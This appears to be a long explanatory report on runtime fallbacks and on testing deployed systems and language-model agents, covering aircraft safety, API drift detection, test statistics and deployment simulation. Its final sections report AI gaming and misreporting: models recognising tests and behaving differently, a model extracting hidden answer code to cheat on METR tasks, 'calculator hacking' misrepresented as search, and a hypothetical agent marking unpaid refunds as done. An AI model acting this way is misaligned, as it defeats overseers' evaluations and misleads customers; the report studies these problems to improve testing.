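The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the state became recoverable, the truck could brake and accelerate several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum time under the simple controller, so that the vehicle is stable before the complex one takes over again. Another option is to make the smallest change to each command that keeps the vehicle safe, which avoids abrupt switching. The truck would then slow down gently before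 it needed to brake hard, but the calculation is more complicated.

### Evidence from aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this system as their main example of the Simplex design, where a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller.

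This is strong evidence that a fallback can work in service, but one rescue does not show how often it works. The system also has an unusually simple job, since the F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training.

Its designers took care to avoid unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". This order makes sense if, as one pilot told researchers, a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

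*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes an experiment more relevant to learning systems. An aircraft had to taxi within six metres of the centre of the runway, although its perception system could fail. When a monitor detected a problem, the aircraft braked to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs to set the monitor's threshold and then tested the monitor on 900 others. Of the runs in which the aircraft stopped, more than 80% would otherwise have ended in failure. The monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception worked throughout, even when the researchers set the tolerated risk as low as 5%. Most unnecessary stops therefore probably followed a real fault that would not have taken the aircraft off the runway.

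*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) measured the delay from such a check in another taxiing experiment. The aircraft's camera-based controller ran 33 times a second on its own and 25 times a second with the failure detector and fallback, which added about 10 ms to each cycle. The researchers had no severe problems with the delay at taxiing speed, but in the truck example 10 ms would use up a fifth of the remaining time.

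NASA has also tested such systems in flight, where the software detected hazards and then directed the aircraft's manoeuvres to avoid them (Ancel, 2024).

### When the fallback is unsafe

A truck that fails a test can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could circle at a safe height, and that a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit. Some systems have no safe state to wait in. A ventilator that stops may kill the patient, so its fallback has to be a simpler way of supplying air.

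Even a good fallback can conflict with another safety rule. Suppose an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may cross into the forbidden area. A single system that considers both dangers could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop and is harder to verify.

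The switch can also fail together with the complex controller if both rely on the same sensors. In the truck example, a radar that measures 57 metres when the obstacle is 47 metres away would delay the braking by half a second, and the truck would hit the obstacle. A faulty navigation sensor could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed.

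A fallback that uses a separate sensor gives better protection. In one version of the camera-based taxiing experiment, the fallback steered by GPS, so a dirty lens would not affect it. Another version slowed the aircraft whenever the detector found a failure, until the camera produced a safe image. This needs no second sensor for steering, but the fallback doesn't start if the detector misses the bad image.

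Shared computers cause the same problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the simple controller or the switch, the guarantee no longer holds.

False alarms can make the fallback dangerous. Suppose a car is following 20 metres behind a truck at 80 km/h, and a false alarm makes the truck brake hard to a stop. If the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car will hit the truck, because it needed a gap of about 33 metres. As we saw earlier, an apparently accurate oracle can produce 99 false alarms for every real one. At that rate, even if every real alarm prevents a crash, the fallback will cause more crashes than it prevents if more than about 1% of false alarms lead to a crash.

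The right balance depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, because an unnecessary opening delays the lift by only a few seconds. For a truck, a graduated response seems safer than an immediate stop. The truck could increase its following distance after a doubtful result, leave the platoon after a second one, and brake hard only if a collision is close.

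### Testing the fallback

A fallback may go unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs the fallback. Fallbacks are therefore good subjects for run-time tests. For example, a parked truck could test its emergency brakes every morning, when a failure would only delay its departure.

Testing the two controllers separately can also support a stronger claim than testing the whole system. Suppose the complex controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 trips, and the fallback fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the failures are independent, they will coincide once in ten million trips. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 million trips without an accident to demonstrate that directly, but only 30,000 trips for the complex controller and 3,000 tests of the fallback if they tested each separately. The fallback tests have to resemble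 the situations in which it would take over, and shared sensors would invalidate the calculation because the failures would no longer be independent. Still, this is probably the most practical way to demonstrate more than the moderate reliability that testing alone can establish.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against a fallback if a simple controller can do the whole job, because the extra parts can also fail and give attackers more to exploit. They also recommend having some confidence in the complex controller beforehand. A truck whose fallback intervenes every few minutes may avoid accidents, but it will be of little use.

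### Finding and repairing the fault

After the immediate danger has passed, engineers have to find the cause. This usually involves four steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. Engineers need the software version, the inputs, the system's state and the timing. They should first check whether the test was wrong.
2. Repair the fault, or go back to an earlier version.
3. Retest the repaired function and everything that depends on it.
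4. Release the new version, preferably to a small group first.

Reproducing the failure can be the slowest step. If it occurs in one run out of 50, engineers need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. After the repair, they need another 149 runs without the failure for reasonable evidence that the repair worked. A single successful run would be almost no evidence, because 98% of runs succeeded before the repair too.

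Engineers may also be unable to tell from a recording of the inputs why a learning system failed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building in tools that record how the system perceived its surroundings and chose its actions. Engineers can then distinguish a programming error from insufficient training data or a broken sensor. These faults may cause the same failure but need different repairs.

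Going back to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy, since that version has already been in service. But the earlier version may contain the same fault, or an older one that the update corrected. It may also be unable to read data that the newer version saved.

Automatic repair is faster still, but a repair can pass the tests and still be wrong. A repair program typically proposes changes and keeps one that passes the tests. Suppose a thermostat fails a test because it doesn't turn on the heat at 15 °C. A change that makes it heat only when the reading is exactly 15 °C would pass that test and leave the house cold at 14 °C. The more changes the program tries, the more likely it is to find a bad one that passes. If it tries 1,000 wrong changes and each has a 1% chance of passing every test, about ten will pass.

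Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the repair program and using them only to judge the result. But if the program tries again each time it fails the hidden tests, those tests gradually become part of the search too. Each repair also creates a new version, so no version of a system that repairs itself every night runs long enough to provide much evidence.

In a Simplex design, engineers can repair the complex controller without having to verify the switch and the simple controller again, because those never depended on how the complex one works. The old safety argument still holds, but engineers must test again whether the system does its job well. If they change the brakes, the sensors or the vehicle's weight, they also have to recalculate the recoverable region.

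### What the rules require after release

Regulators increasingly want evidence from systems in use, but none of the rules below lets automatic run-time tests replace a legally required approval.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the broadest duties. Providers of high-risk systems must test them before release, then collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Under a later amendment, the high-risk duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Run-time tests could supply some of the required data, but providers could also comply by other means.

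Under the Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The exception does not cover a system that repairs itself in ways nobody foresaw.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, and issued guidance on it for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain its fracture-detection program on images from a new X-ray machine, and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. Of these rules, this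 one comes closest to basing a release on test results. But the agency approves the device and the tests beforehand, and the company has to run the tests before it releases the change.

US federal law does not require road vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the safety standards. The federal road safety agency requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and since June 2025 it has given them five days to report the most serious ones. These reports cover harm that has already occurred, but not near misses or the results of run-time tests. The EU requires approval for fully automated vehicles and also asks manufacturers to report on their safety in service.

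The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives the most detailed advice on testing after release. It applies to military systems and is "not a directive". Because complete testing before release is often impossible, it recommends continuous monitoring, regular tests in realistic situations, and teams that try to make the system fail. It warns that this testing needs permanent staff and equipment and may disrupt normal operations, but it gives no figures for the cost or the number of faults found.

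The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, partly because a reliable fallback lets testers try riskier situations. It acknowledges that the boundary of safe behaviour is hard to define when many conditions matter at once.

The guidebook quotes a separate directive that sets binding rules for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. If the weapon is changed after the first operational tests, testers must check again that critical safety features still work, using automated tools whenever feasible. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, they must test its behaviour in that state. If a change alters how the weapon switches between states, they may have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system.

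## Testing language models and AI agents in service

Suppose FooZon builds a customer-service agent on a language model rented from a supplier. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds through the shop's own software. Customers can type anything, and a question may have many right answers, worded differently. FooZon's engineers cannot inspect the model, and the supplier can change it without telling them.

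The agent may also answer the same question differently each time. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. At a *temperature* setting of zero it should always choose the most probable token, but the answers still vary a little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities shift slightly depending on which machine handles a request and which other requests it processes at the same time. One wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed, so testers have to compare failure rates.

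Long chains of actions magnify small changes in reliability. If any mistake ruins a task, an agent that takes 50 actions per task and gets each one right 99.9% of the time will complete 95% of its tasks. If its reliability per action falls to 99.8%, it will complete only 90%.

### Faults that suppliers found late

In August 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic. A later change in how the company distributed its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). The other two bugs corrupted some answers and interfered with the choice of tokens. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports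 that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had declined. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three product changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic. The model itself was sound, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* notes that the API, through which other companies' programs use the model, was unaffected. Testing the model through the API would therefore not have revealed the decline.

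One of these faults appeared only after a pause. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that an update was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. A test that opens a new conversation and asks one question can't trigger this fault. FooZon's tests should therefore use the whole agent, and some should include long conversations and pauses.

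Ordinary alarms miss such faults because the servers still return well-formed text. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies silent failures, lists three causes of an apparent change in a model: an update by the supplier, a change in what users send, and prompts so long that the answers get worse. It concludes that builders have to monitor the answers, for example their length and quality, because counting technical errors will not reveal the problem.

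### Measuring change from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study. It compared how accurately the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

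The newsletter AI Snake Oil objected that the study's first version tested only primes, so a model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would seem to have lost its ability. It argued that all the model versions were guessing. The criticism of the test set was fair, but the 84.0% figure comes from a later set with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

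Still, the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become less capable. In June it didn't follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. A company whose software relied on the old behaviour would have had the same problem whether the model had become less capable or had only stopped following the instruction.

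Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had released under different names. Later researchers looked for unannounced changes to models whose names stayed the same. *You've Changed* (2025) compares simple features of the answers from two dates, such as the number of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send only the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which 23% of the services they checked will return on request. They then compare the average probabilities from two periods. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of further training.

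The researchers checked 189 *endpoints*, each a single model offered by a single supplier, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. They found no changes in OpenAI's models over 6.9 endpoint-years, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

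Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model tips the balance:

1. Send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produced different answers.
2. Send each of these 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.
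3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

If a prompt produces two answers equally often, three answers will be the same by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, every prompt will give three matching answers in only about one in 1,000 checks. If that happens, the model has probably changed.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them, in which the supplier Together AI replaced a Mistral model with a different one. This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the data cover a short period and mostly cheap services, so they do not show that changes have become more common.

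These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at handling refunds. They are most useful for triggering a larger set of tests.

### How many runs reveal a decline

FooZon can write *probes*, fixed test conversations that a program repeats on a schedule. In one, a customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent should offer a refund of the right amount. The probes use a copy of the order system so no money moves.

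Suppose the agent has been passing 95% of its runs, and FooZon wants to notice a fall to 90%. The number of runs needed before and after the suspected change is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old pass rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs before and 430 after.

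| Pass rate falls from 95% to | Runs before | Runs after |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 137 | 137 |
| 90% | 431 | 431 |
| 94% | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 94.6% | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The last row shows roughly the effect Anthropic's first bug would have had at the start, if half of the 0.8% of requests it affected then had failed as a result. No reasonable set of probes would have detected the bug at that stage.

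FooZon can reduce the number of new runs it needs to about 185 if it has already measured the old pass rate on thousands of runs. It can also reduce the number by comparing each probe's result with its earlier result, which cancels out differences in difficulty between probes. If a change breaks 6% of the answers and repairs 1%, about 220 probes are then enough. But repeating 43 probes ten times each is not as good as using 430 different ones, since the results would describe only those 43 situations.

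How often probes run also affects whether they catch a temporary fault. Willison records a fault that affected some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A weekly probe would have had a one-in-three chance of running during that time.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. If FooZon compares a new batch of runs with a well-measured baseline every day for 30 days, and nothing changes, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps that chance below 5%, but roughly doubles the number of runs needed each day.

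A *sequential test* is more economical because it adds up the evidence from all the runs and lets engineers look at any time. For a fall from 95% to 90%, it works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each pass, multiply the score by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. After each failure, multiply it by 0.10/0.05, or 2.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a 90% pass rate divided by its probability at 95%. If the pass rate is still 95%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2), and the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. If the pass rate is 90% from the start, the alarm comes after about 160 runs on average. This is far fewer than 430, mainly because the method assumes the old pass rate is known.

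The method works less well over long periods because the score usually shrinks towards zero while all is well, and after a few months it would take a very long time to climb back. A CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes this by keeping the score from falling below 1. With this floor, a false alarm will eventually occur, so engineers use a higher threshold. At a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 runs apart, and usually much further, while the test detects the fall in fewer than 370 runs on average.

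Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They needed a strict rule because they made about 375,000 hourly checks, and a test at the 5% significance level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. They mention CUSUM, a more complex method, as a possible improvement.

### Scoring real conversations

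Probes cover only situations that somebody thought of. FooZon can also take a random sample of real conversations each day, remove the personal data, and have code and a language model judge them. The sample has the same mix of requests as real use, so FooZon can use its failure rate to estimate the rate across all conversations.

The judge's mistakes make a decline harder to see. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the judge detects 80% of failures but also wrongly reports 5% of good conversations. The reported rate rises only from 8.75% to 12.5%. To detect the rise, FooZon needs about 1,050 conversations from before it and another 1,050 from after, compared with 430 from each period with a perfect judge. If the judge is also a rented model, it may change too. Engineers can check for this by having the judge rescore the same few hundred old conversations at regular intervals.

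Comparing both kinds of result helps to locate a problem.

| Probes | Real conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model or the agent's software has changed |
| Steady | Worse | Customers ask for different things, or the fault lies in a situation that the probes don't cover |
| Worse | Steady | The change affects requests that customers rarely make, or the probes are out of date |

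### Comparing versions and simulating customers

FooZon can also compare a new version of its agent with the old one in an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of customers during the same week. A sale or a change in the rented model is then likely to affect both groups, so the comparison is fairer than one between this month and last month. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a commercial tool for such tests.

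The sample-size formula assumes independent conversations, but one customer's conversations tend to succeed or fail together. If each customer has ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.3, FooZon needs 3.7 times as many conversations, or about 1,600 per version. As with any canary release, a bad new version affects real people.

A language model can instead play the customer. *From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) recommends using such synthetic users, with different personalities, to test multi-turn conversations before release. A simulated customer can plead for a refund after the deadline, claim to own someone else's order, or change its mind halfway through. These tests are good at finding unwanted behaviour, as AgenTest's awkward customers showed, but they can't show how often it occurs in real use.

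### What the tests cost

The cost depends mostly on how much text the models read and write. The table assumes that a chat test uses 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and that an agent takes 30 steps, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 at each. The judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for a chat, and reads 40,000 and writes 1,000 for an agent's record.

| Price per million tokens (input / output) | 430 chat tests | 430 agent tests |
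|---|---|---|
| $0.38 / $1.20 | $0.85 | $113 |
| $3 / $12 | $7.50 | $908 |

The lower price is the average for the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored in early 2026. The higher price is the one Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, and the newest models may cost more. At the higher price, daily agent tests would cost about $330,000 a year, so most companies would run them weekly or after a suspected change. The judge accounts for about 6% of the cost of an agent test, because the agent rereads its growing record at every step.

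Handling failures also takes people's time. At a pass rate of 95%, 430 runs produce about 22 failures, which take an engineer more than five hours at 15 minutes each.

Only detecting that a model has changed is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year with border inputs and $0.14 with token probabilities. Sampling answers to 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, and this method detected changes slightly less accurately than token probabilities did. DailyBench, a public project that ran broader tests on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

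### Predicting behaviour from old conversations

A supplier would like to know before release how often a new model will misbehave in service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict this for OpenAI's models from recorded conversations, a form of ex-vivo testing:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
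2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Have a language model check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They finalised their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their other predictions were retrospective.

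OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

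For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the method was not significantly better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its predictions were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Guessing would do at least as well as eight of 11 in 11% of cases, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much.

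The same language model judged both the predictions and the real conversations, so misbehaviour it consistently overlooks would not show up as an error. The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Like shadow running, it relies on recorded conversations, in which users were replying to the old model and can't react to the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

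Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public ones instead. Predictions from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

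### When a model recognises a test

A language model may detect that a conversation is a test and behave differently, whereas a thermostat responds to a false reading of 15 °C exactly as it would to a real one. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes have already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how others would check or grade it.

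| Conversations | Classified as a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed from real ones | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The first column therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other columns come closer to measuring that, but they miss anything the model did not write down.

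A model's ability to recognise tests could make its failure rate look much lower than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It would misbehave in one test in 5,000 and have a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it passes them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 1,000, although its rate in ordinary conversations is one in 50. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error.

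A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse, as Mythos 5 may have done in AISI's cyber tests.

Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified them as tests no more often than live ones. FooZon could do the same by building its probes from real customers' messages, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. For agents, the tools have to look real too. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in OpenAI's internal programming work. At first, a model choosing between a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator received the original records, the right version of the code, and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge, so another model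 might find clues that it missed.

Nobody yet knows how often recognising a test changes what a model does, or how often a model recognises a test without writing it down. These measurements also come from a single company's models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a future model that misbehaves much less in tests may have learned to avoid detection.

### How the scoring rule can change a result

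METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on what counts as a pass. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

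GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
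|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out these runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs were the same each time. The figures differ so much because they depend heavily on a few long tasks, and excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

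How a company counts cheating affects an ordinary pass rate less, but it can still determine whether the company releases a new version. Suppose FooZon's old agent completes 80 of 100 test tasks and never cheats. The new one completes 74 honestly and passes another 12 by marking an order as refunded without paying the customer. If FooZon checks only the order's status, the pass rate seems to have improved from 80% to 86%. If it counts the false refunds as failures, the pass rate has fallen to 74%. FooZon should decide how to count cheating before it sees the results, and report the number of suspected cheats separately.
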